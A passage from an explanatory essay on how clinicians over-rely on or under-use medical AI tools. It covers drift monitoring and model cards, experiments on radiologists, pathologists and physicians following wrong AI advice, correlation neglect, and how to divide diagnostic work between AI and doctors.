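Even so, model cards could do little about drift at a particular hospital. A card could state how often the developer planned to update the model, but not whether the model had started missing more cases there. Cards were also the developer's own account of the tool, which may be wrong. California's letter mentions a developer that settled with the Texas attorney general over false claims about its products. The model-card requirement applied only to tools supplied through certified record systems, so it wouldn't have covered lung-clot software that a radiology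 department bought separately.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the same 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with each update. A large hospital group can probably insist on that. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is less likely to have staff who could run its own checks. Few other safeguards would reveal a fall in accuracy. Device recalls seldom concern lost accuracy, and many predictive tools are outside the FDA's review. Craige describes the agency's work on detecting drift after release as still preliminary.

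### What missing monitoring should do to the default

An unmonitored tool's accuracy may have fallen without anyone knowing, but the lack of monitoring isn't evidence that it has. Clinicians should therefore trust such a tool somewhat less by default, but they needn't stop trusting it.

If 15% of patients have clots and a tool matches the pooled accuracy of FDA-cleared tools, about 90% of its lung-clot alerts are right. If there is a one-in-five chance that the false-alarm rate has tripled since the last test, which would mean only 75% of alerts are right, the radiologist's confidence in an alert should fall to about 87%. If there is instead a one-in-five chance that sensitivity has fallen to 80%, the chance of a clot after a negative output rises from 1.3% to about 1.8%. The one-in-five figure is only an illustration, but it would have to be much higher to justify ignoring the tool.

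A known change calls for a bigger adjustment. If the hospital has replaced its scanners or installed a new version of the tool since its last local test, that result may no longer apply. Until someone repeats the test, the radiologist should rely on the published figures and the wide range around them, as if the hospital had never tested the tool.

The lack of monitoring matters most where no radiologist checks the software's results. A radiologist who reads every scan will catch some of the clots that a worsening tool misses. If the hospital lets the software clear its lowest-scoring scans without a radiologist reading them, nobody will catch the clots it misses there, and the same error can affect patients for months. A hospital that can't check a random sample of those scans should have radiologists read them all.

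## How often clinicians follow AI when it is wrong

A radiologist who reads every scan can still miss a clot that the software missed, if they rely on the software's answer when in doubt. Doctors who want clinicians to judge each output on its merits rely on them to notice errors. In experiments that tested this, clinicians often followed the AI when it was wrong, though the reported rate depends heavily on how the researchers counted these cases.

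### How researchers measure over-reliance

The cleanest method, which von Felten and colleagues used, is to record a person's answer before and after the AI gives advice. Researchers can then calculate the share of correct first answers that wrong advice overturned.

Many published figures use a different denominator, which can change the result greatly. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of the resulting 5,264 pairs of answers, and the pathologist's AI-assisted answer matched the error in 93 of those. But in 81 of the 93, the pathologist was also wrong without AI, so pathologists went from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in only 12.

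| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that the pathologist's answer matched | 93 of 120 | 78% |
| Correct unaided answers that wrong outputs overturned | 12 of at most 39 | At least 31% |
| Overturned answers as a share of all readings | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |

The figure of 39 is an upper limit, because the pathologists were wrong without AI in at least 81 of the 120 cases. All three percentages describe the same behaviour. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging experiment, counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. This measure, which is the one in the top row, counts mistakes that doctors would have made anyway as caused by the AI.

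Counting how often wrong AI advice overturns a clinician's correct answer misses cases where the AI reinforces an answer that was already wrong. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI sometimes repeated a pathologist's own wrong estimate, giving the pathologist less reason to reconsider it.

When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far the advice moved it:

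weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely).

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on over-reliance on AI in radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists graded mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from normal to highly suspicious. They believed that an AI system was suggesting the grades, but the researchers controlled the suggestions and made the first ten correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

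| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop from about 80% to 20% may include the benefit of right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. The study compared mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, but compared neither with unaided reading. If inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

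AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a newer experiment that did record unaided readings. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan gave six breast radiologists 200 mammography examinations and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. The radiologists followed the altered suggestions 36.1% of the time when they saw them before deciding, and abandoned a correct first reading in 33.9% of the altered cases when they saw them afterwards.

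That second figure is a share of all the altered cases, including those the radiologist initially got wrong. Unaided, the radiologists were right on about 86% of the unaltered cases. If they were equally accurate on the altered ones, they gave up about 39% of their correct answers. Forming an opinion first gave them little protection in this experiment, although adding heat maps roughly halved both rates.

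More experienced readers tend to follow wrong AI suggestions less often, but the size of the difference varies between studies. In Milan, when radiologists saw the altered suggestions first, the least experienced followed 41.7% of them and the most experienced followed 30.0%, though each group had only two people. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly flagged for a bulging artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly flagged scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. The most experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI.

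People also follow wrong advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI. A radiologist who defers to a mistaken colleague may defer to mistaken software for similar reasons.

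### When AI misses a cancer

In those experiments the radiologist could see the AI's wrong answer and question it, but when AI misses a cancer, it may not mark anything. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how such misses affect readers in Britain's breast screening programme in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI product. A camera tracked their eyes both times.

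The software had missed 14 cancers in the set. Median sensitivity for those cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it, so a typical reader found ten of them without AI but only five or six with it. This result would follow if readers habitually treated a missing alert as an all-clear, which Karraz and Shahin call "AI omission trust".

On 14 normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. If the readers were simply obeying the software, we would expect specificity to fall. But every reader did the AI round second, so anything else that made them recall fewer women in that round would also have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. A group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have shown how much of the change came from the software.

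The eye-tracking results are weaker evidence than the cancers readers missed. When the software missed a cancer, readers paused on a spot 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it, or about one pause fewer over a half-minute reading. Taib, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), attributes the undetected cancers to reduced search, but one fewer pause seems too little to explain why detections fell by nearly half. Readers may have looked at some of the undetected cancers and judged them harmless because the software had not marked them.

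AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advise manufacturers to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. But lowering the AI's threshold to catch more cancers would usually add marks, and median reading time was 34 seconds with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds with none.

AI can also help radiologists find more cancers by directing their attention to the right place. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tracked the eyes of 12 screening radiologists who used an approved AI tool. According to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, the tool made them more accurate and helped them spend more of their attention on suspicious areas. But radiologists who look harder where the tool points may find fewer cancers when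 it points to the wrong place.

### Pathologists under time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test may miss a mutation if a sample has too few tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again while seeing a working AI model's estimates. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

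An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts moved their estimate across this threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. The change corrected a wrong estimate in 29 cases and made a correct one wrong in 38.

The study's headline rate of 7% is 38 out of all 560 assisted estimates. The rate at which wrong advice overturned correct first answers must be higher, because the AI was right in many of the 560. Some of the 38 changes may also have happened without AI. An expert who guesses 23% one week could easily guess 27% two weeks later, and nobody in the study estimated the same image twice without AI.

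By this count, the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' average error fell; with no time limit, it went from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. The count includes only estimates that cross the 25% line, so it leaves out improvements such as a move from 60% to 50% when the true value is 45%.

For half the images, the experts had ten seconds to answer. Wrong advice overturned 19 correct answers with the time limit and 19 without it. The resulting errors averaged 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. With only 19 cases in each group, the difference could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger that hurried experts relied more on the AI in general. Their average on a version of the weight of advice rose from 0.48 without the limit to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase.

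The same measure fell with experience. It also fell when the AI's estimate was worse than the expert's own, but not to zero, so bad advice still influenced the experts. They could partly tell good advice from bad, which gives some support for judging each output individually.

### Wrong advice from an LLM

Clinicians can easily compare a mark on a mammogram with the image, but an LLM's diagnosis comes with an argument that can be persuasive even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how doctors handle such mistakes. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received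 the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

| | Unaltered advice | Advice with planted errors | Difference between the averages | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

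The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so subtracting one average from the other doesn't reproduce them. Both the adjusted and the simple differences cover all six cases, so they understate the effect on the three altered ones. If the errors had no effect on the other three, a gap of 11.6 points across all six cases means a gap of about 23 points on the altered ones. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

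The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planted errors as subtle but detectable by trained doctors. Many of the doctors missed them. We can't tell from the trial whether the training helped because, as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so although physicians given flawed advice did worse than those given good advice, they may not have done worse than they would have alone.

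### Whether doctors learn from the results

A doctor who follows a wrong AI output might learn from the outcome and be more careful next time. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. The physicians treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

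The classification was worthless because the drug was equally effective in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. The physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | First experiment: "highly sensitive" | First experiment: "less sensitive" | Second experiment: "highly sensitive" | Second experiment: "less sensitive" |
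|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians' choices about whom to treat helped hide the AI's error. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and saw 19 recover, then treated about 17 of the others and saw 12 recover. The recovery rate was about 70% in both groups, but a physician who remembered only the number of recoveries would think the drug worked better in the first.

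Each physician also saw too few patients to disprove the classification. With 27 and 17 treated patients, a physician could easily miss a true difference of 20 percentage points between the groups. Someone who trusted the AI at the start could reasonably still trust it at the end of the first experiment.

The physicians' ratings are harder to excuse in the second experiment. A typical physician left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw 13 recover, the same rate as with the drug, yet physicians gave the drug a rating of 47 for these patients. In both experiments, the average rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, the recovery rate with treatment. Many physicians may have rated the drug by how often treated patients recovered and ignored the untreated ones.

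The setting was artificial, and real doctors know much more about their patients. But doctors get weaker feedback in a hospital than in this setting, because they learn many outcomes late or never. Experience alone is therefore unlikely to correct a clinician's confidence in a tool.

### How far the experiments resemble practice

Most of these experiments contained far more AI errors than a clinician would meet at work.

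| Study | Share of outputs that were wrong | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | Planted |
| Pesapane's study, in AuntMinnieEurope | 30% | Planted |
| Trial of 44 physicians | 50% in the group with flawed advice | Planted |
| Taib and colleagues | 47% | Real, but chosen to be common |
| Guo and colleagues | 2.3% | Real, as they arose |

The AI's error rate has a large effect on clinicians' overall accuracy. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, inexperienced radiologists graded about 62% of mammograms correctly when 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong. If they had behaved the same way when only 2.3% were wrong, they would have graded about 78% correctly. But they might have behaved differently, because frequent errors can make people suspicious. Clinicians who see a mistake only once a month may be more likely to follow it.

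Researchers can also plant errors in cases that clinicians would otherwise get right, so the wrong advice can turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. Real AI errors tend to occur in cases that clinicians also find hard. In Guo and colleagues' trial, the pathologists were wrong without AI in at least two-thirds of the cases that the AI got wrong. Real errors may therefore overturn fewer correct answers than planted ones do, but clinicians are also less able to catch them.

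The mix of patients was also unusual, because half of the examinations in Pesapane's study showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening. Suppose 7 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer and the software misses a tenth of those cancers. If radiologists' sensitivity for the missed cancers fell by 32 percentage points, as it did in the eye-tracking study, they would overlook about one extra cancer for every 4,500 women screened. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported reading found about six more cancers for every 4,500 women, and that gain already accounts for any cancers radiologists overlooked because the software missed them.

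Participants in these experiments could not harm a patient or face a lawsuit. Real consequences might make clinicians check more carefully, though the mock-juror studies suggest that fear of a lawsuit could also make them accept more alerts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It cites an experiment with 2,784 participants who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, as it usually does in a busy department.

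The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians at every level of experience, but they don't give a rate that a hospital could apply to its own radiologists. Pesapane and colleagues present their figures as a controlled demonstration, not an estimate for real screening.

### When following an error is still the best policy

Suppose software for detecting lung clots raises 100 alerts, of which 90 are correct. One radiologist accepts them all. Another rejects any alert that the scan seems to contradict, and so rejects 8 of the 10 false alerts but also 9 of the 90 correct ones.

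| | Accepts every alert | Rejects some alerts |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts accepted | 10 | 2 |
| Correct alerts rejected | 0 | 9 |
| Total errors | 10 | 11 |

The first radiologist would get the worst possible score in an experiment that measured only over-reliance, because that radiologist followed the AI every time it was wrong. But the second radiologist made more mistakes, 11 in total, and nine of them were missed clots. If missing a clot is worse than treating a patient who has none, the second radiologist's record is even worse by comparison.

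Let *p* be the share of alerts that are right, *h* the share of false alerts the radiologist rejects, and *f* the share of correct alerts the radiologist rejects. If both kinds of error are equally bad, rejecting alerts reduces the total number of errors only when

*h* / *f* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

For the second radiologist, the left side is 0.8/0.1, or 8. When 90% of alerts are correct, the right side is 9, so accepting every alert is slightly better. At a hospital where only 70% are correct, the right side is about 2.3, and the second radiologist would make 13 errors per 100 alerts, compared with 30 for someone who accepted them all. Whether questioning alerts reduces errors therefore depends on how often the alerts are correct, so radiologists need to know that rate for their own software.

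Following a good AI tool can prevent many more errors than it causes. In Guo and colleagues' study, pathologists using AI corrected 477 answers they had got wrong without it, while wrong advice led them to change 12 correct answers. Medical Economics reports that where AI alone outperforms people, adding a person to double-check its work has lowered accuracy.

When a clinician follows a wrong AI suggestion, this is poor evidence that their default level of confidence was wrong, unless they had good reason to expect the error. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row during training. A tool that is wrong 30% of the time would produce such a run only about 3% of the time, so the training cases made the tool look more reliable than it was. Their high starting confidence was reasonable, although an experienced radiologist should still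 have rejected a suggestion that the image plainly contradicted.

Nobody told the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments how accurate the classification was, or whether anyone had tested it. In the first experiment, they still rated its reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, and they withheld an effective drug from 44% of the patients classified as less sensitive.

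## How often clinicians discount AI when it is right

A clinician who is wary of wrong outputs may also dismiss correct ones. This under-reliance is hard to spot, because a radiologist who rejects a correct alert seems to be exercising independent judgement. In one large experiment, most radiologists would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI's answers, yet seeing those answers improved their average accuracy little or not at all.

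### An AI that beat most radiologists but didn't help them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's predicted probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

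The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray. Its AUROC on the two main findings was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Participants had read about its accuracy and studied 50 examples of its output, and only 16% thought it inaccurate. When they could see its predictions, the probabilities they gave were 18% closer to the AI's.

Even so, their answers were on average no closer to the experts' verdict. The clinical history did reduce the average error, but only by 4%.

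The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Seeing the AI's prediction helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were already confident that the finding was absent.

More information can't make a perfect reasoner worse on average, so the radiologists must have been badly combining the AI's predictions with their own views. Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. Counting shared evidence twice in this way is a form of correlation neglect.

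### How the two errors combine

Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' reasoning with a modified version of Bayes' rule:

log(odds after the AI's output) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The weights *b* and *d* measure how strongly the radiologist responds to the AI and to their own opinion. If both are 1, and the likelihood ratio reflects only the information the AI adds to the radiologist's own evidence, the equation is Bayes' rule. A radiologist with a *b* of 0.5 multiplies the odds by the square root of the likelihood ratio.

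Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a lung clot at 20% (odds of 0.25) and then sees an alert with a likelihood ratio of 6.3, the figure for the older models that Soffer and colleagues reviewed. Suppose also that the software mostly picked up features the radiologist had already noticed, so the alert should multiply the odds by only 3.

| How the radiologist treats the alert | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a clot |
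|---|---|---|
| Independent, full weight | 6.3 | 61% |
| Independent, half weight | 2.5 | 39% |
| Allows for shared evidence, full weight (correct) | 3 | 43% |
| Allows for shared evidence, half weight | 1.7 | 30% |

The radiologist who makes both errors estimates 39%, close to the correct 43%. Correcting only one error makes the estimate worse. A radiologist who trusted the software fully but ignored the overlap would be far too confident, and one who allowed for the overlap but discounted the software would not be confident enough.

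The errors cancel neatly here because of the numbers chosen. With the values Agarwal and colleagues estimated, a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, this radiologist would reach only 32%.

Ignoring the overlap can also move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of X-rays show a certain finding, a radiologist puts the chance at 60% because of a faint shadow, and the AI says 30%. Since 30% is well above the usual 10%, treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence would raise the radiologist's estimate to 85%. But if the AI analysed the same shadow and treated it as weaker evidence, the estimate should probably fall. Giving the AI a low weight, such as a *b* of 0.26, would reduce the error, but the estimate would still rise to 68%.

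This matches the experiment, where radiologists who saw an AI prediction between 20% and 60% gave higher probabilities on average than they did without it, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. The next table sorts the readings by how the radiologist should have responded. The error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the experts' verdict, and it averaged 22 percentage points.

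| Correct response, compared with treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error when the AI was visible |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, at least as large | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Same direction, but smaller | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares, these changes come to almost exactly zero.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This counts against another possible explanation, fear of lawsuits, which might make them willing to raise an estimate after seeing the AI but not to lower one.

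How much radiologists seem to neglect the AI appears to depend on what else the equation assumes about them, so the estimated weights shouldn't be read as fixed traits. When Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version that allowed for the shared evidence, the estimate of *b* changed to 0.53, although that version fitted the data less well.

The equation may also be wrong for some kinds of advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 members of the US public judged from photographs whether people were over 21, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Under Bayes' rule, a recommendation with a likelihood ratio of 6.3 raises a 50% estimate to 86%, but a 2% estimate only to 11%. Participants instead changed their minds most when the AI contradicted a firm opinion and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Two other models predicted their answers better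 on average than the equation did. That AI gave only a verdict, whereas CheXpert gave probabilities, so the result is more relevant to yes-or-no alerts.

### When a second opinion adds little

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the overlap between a doctor's and an AI's judgments can matter. Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. Before the AI's result is known, a patient the doctor flags has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. A flag from the AI as well raises that to 83.1% if the two err independently, but adds nothing if the AI always flags the same patients as the doctor.

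If the AI relied on exactly the same evidence as the doctor, its flag would add no information, and the chance that the diagnosis was right would still be 6.5%. A doctor who mistook the agreement for independent confirmation would put that chance at 83%.

In their model, the benefit of showing someone an AI's answer is the value of the new information minus the loss from misusing it. That loss is zero for a person who reasons perfectly, but for anyone else it can exceed the value of the information, in which case they would do better without the AI.

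*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends this model to people who distrust the AI. It defines overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The table applies the paper's formulas to a doctor who is right 80% of the time alone and ignores the overlap completely. It shows how accurate the AI must be on its own for the two together to be more accurate than either alone.

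| Overlap | Doctor's weight on the AI | AI accuracy at which the pair does best |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Full | Anything above chance, up to 86% |
| 50% | Half | Anything above chance, up to 84% |
| 90% | Full | 77% to 81% |
| 90% | Half | 74% to 81% |

When the AI is above these ranges, it does better alone. At 90% overlap, the doctor does better alone if the AI is below the range. In that case, giving the AI half weight protects the doctor against a weak tool by reducing double counting. At 50% overlap, there is less double counting to reduce, and giving the AI half weight mostly wastes good advice.

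Kong and colleagues then tested the model on records of people answering multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from an LLM. The estimated overlap was low, about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for a smaller model. With help, the share of correct answers rose from 61% to 82%, but people gave the LLM only about a quarter of the weight they should have. When GPT-4o disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right switched 92% of the time and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%.

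These people weren't doctors, and they took some account of the overlap, unlike the doctor in the table, who ignores it. The comparison with the X-ray experiment is still useful because a radiologist and an AI reading the same image probably share far more evidence than a member of the public and GPT-4o answering a physics question. Some caution about the AI's agreement is therefore justified in radiology, though the same caution would be excessive elsewhere.

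### Which radiologists gain

In the X-ray experiment, 48% of radiologists did better with the AI on the two main findings. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, examined how these radiologists differed from the rest, using the same data but all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions. Across these findings, average accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61% with AI, or about one fewer error in every 190 judgements. Some of this gain may come from a part of the experiment in which radiologists saw the AI's predictions only on their second look at each case.

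Less accurate radiologists tended to gain more, which makes sense because they had more errors to correct. On average, a radiologist one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 percentage points more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more, by about 0.5 points for each standard deviation of calibration.

These effects are small. The calibration effect was no longer statistically significant when Martin used a different measure of calibration, or in two of the three parts of the experiment analysed alone. It is still plausible, because a radiologist who knows which of their own readings are unreliable can tell when the AI's opinion is worth more than theirs.

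### What radiologists did with lung-clot alerts

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed radiologists for five years after their hospitals began to introduce software that detects lung clots, whereas experiments last for hours or weeks. Their records cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at eight sites, including the years before the software arrived. Overall, radiologists agreed with 97% of negative outputs and 84% of alerts. They rejected 30% of alerts in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rejection rate roughly levelled off.

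These figures don't show how many of the rejected alerts were right, because the researchers could compare the software only with the radiologists' own reports. If the software was as accurate as the FDA-cleared tools that DePry and colleagues pooled, about 15% of its alerts would be false at hospitals where 10% of scans show a clot. Of every 100 alerts, radiologists who rejected 30% would then have dismissed at least 15 correct ones, and those who rejected 12% would have accepted at least three false ones.

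The fall could mean that radiologists learned from experience that most alerts were right, or that they became complacent and stopped checking. The table uses invented figures for 100 alerts, 85 of them right, to show how either could produce the same 12%.

| | Correct alerts rejected | False alerts rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 | 12 | 21 |
| Second year, after learning | 1 | 11 | 5 |
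| Second year, after becoming complacent | 7 | 5 | 17 |

To tell these apart, the hospitals could have experts re-read a random sample of accepted and rejected alerts from each year without seeing the software's answer or the original report. If radiologists had learned, they would still be rejecting most of the false alerts, whereas complacent radiologists would be rejecting far fewer. The sample should include the same radiologists each year, since staff changes could also alter the rejection rate, and the hospitals would need to know whether the vendor had updated the software. In this example, even the complacent radiologists make fewer errors than in the first year, when they rejected so many correct alerts.

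Later scans give only weak evidence about whether the rejected alerts were correct. The published figures imply that only 26 patients had another scan within 30 days of a rejected alert. In eight of them, the software and the radiologist both found a clot on the later scan. The radiologist may have missed those clots on the first scan, or the clots may have formed afterward.

Rejection rates also varied widely between radiologists. In the fifth year, the typical radiologist rejected almost no alerts, but some still rejected about half. Part of this spread is probably chance. The median radiologist read about five of these scans a month, which would produce roughly seven alerts a year. A radiologist whose true rejection rate was 16% would reject three or more of seven alerts about 9% of the time.

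Radiologists' agreement with the alerts didn't rise or fall steadily with how closely they examined them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image behind an alert. Radiologists who did this for about 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of alerts, as did those who did it for about 45%. A group in between, at 26%, agreed with 91%. The researchers suggest that some radiologists disagree because they ignore the software and others because they check it carefully. A hospital that looked only at rejection rates couldn't distinguish the two groups.

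Radiologists diagnosed a clot on 10.1% of scans before the software arrived and 10.3% afterwards. Other things changed over those years, including a large rise in emergency scans, so this doesn't show that the software made no difference. The researchers plan to use differences in when sites introduced the software to estimate its effect on diagnoses and patients' health.

### Doctors working with an LLM

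A 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that physicians with access to an LLM diagnosed written cases no better than those with conventional resources, and significantly worse than the LLM alone. One proposed explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to prompt it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the cases and scoring from the earlier trial to test a different way of working with GPT-4. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the clinician, then set out where its analysis and the clinician's agreed and disagreed, and critique both. They randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see GPT-4's analysis either before or after giving their own.

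| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who saw the LLM's analysis after their own | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the LLM's analysis first | 85% |
| LLM alone | 87% |

Clinicians using the LLM were not significantly worse than the LLM alone, so most of the gap seen in 2024 had closed. The LLM's score on its own was similar in both trials, which suggests that the new workflow explains much of the improvement. Among clinicians who gave their own answers first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the LLM's analysis, but fell in 8%.

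The same people answered first with conventional resources and then again after consulting the LLM, so some of the gain from 75% to 82% might have come from having a second attempt.

A newer trial, ALLIANCE, shows how large that effect can be. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that 82 physicians diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases before and after using either a certified LLM tool or ordinary search. The share of cases in which their leading diagnosis was correct rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the LLM and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary search. Without the search group, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the LLM. This objection doesn't apply to the 85% in Everett and colleagues' trial, because those clinicians answered only once and were assigned at random.

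Physicians in ALLIANCE who used the LLM took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for those who used search, and their mistakes were no more common. Yesil Science warns that this amounts to making confident mistakes faster, but saving nearly two minutes per case could help a doctor with a full waiting room.

Unlike some other recent studies, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a gain in accuracy, along with the over-reliance that other experiments have found.

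Everett and colleagues also found a problem that makes correlation neglect more likely. In a sample of 58 cases, they checked how often the LLM's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the clinician's. It did so in 3% of cases when the LLM went first and in 48% when the clinician went first. The LLM seems to have been influenced by the clinician's answers, despite its instructions. A doctor who types in a suspected diagnosis and gets it back therefore has little reason to be more confident in it. Giving the LLM only the facts of the case would make its opinion more independent.

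### Whether to keep doctors and AI apart

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI". They used the AI's prediction for each X-ray to calculate who should decide whether it shows cloudy areas in the lungs: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. Even when missing the finding is very harmful, the AI alone should decide roughly half of the cases. Most of the others should go to a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction. Compared with radiologists reading everything unaided, the most accurate division of the work reduced harmful errors and saved $4.90 of the $10 cost of each reading.

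This is the strongest experimental support for fixing roles in advance. It also shows that two opinions aren't always better than one. An ideal combination of the radiologists' readings and the AI's predictions would have had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists didn't achieve that gain, and they took slightly longer with the AI than without it.

The pathologists in Guo and colleagues' study and the radiologists in MASAI gained a good deal from seeing an AI's output, although MASAI also used the software's score to divide up the work. Neither result shows that seeing the output is better than the best division of roles, but both are good evidence that clinicians can benefit from it.

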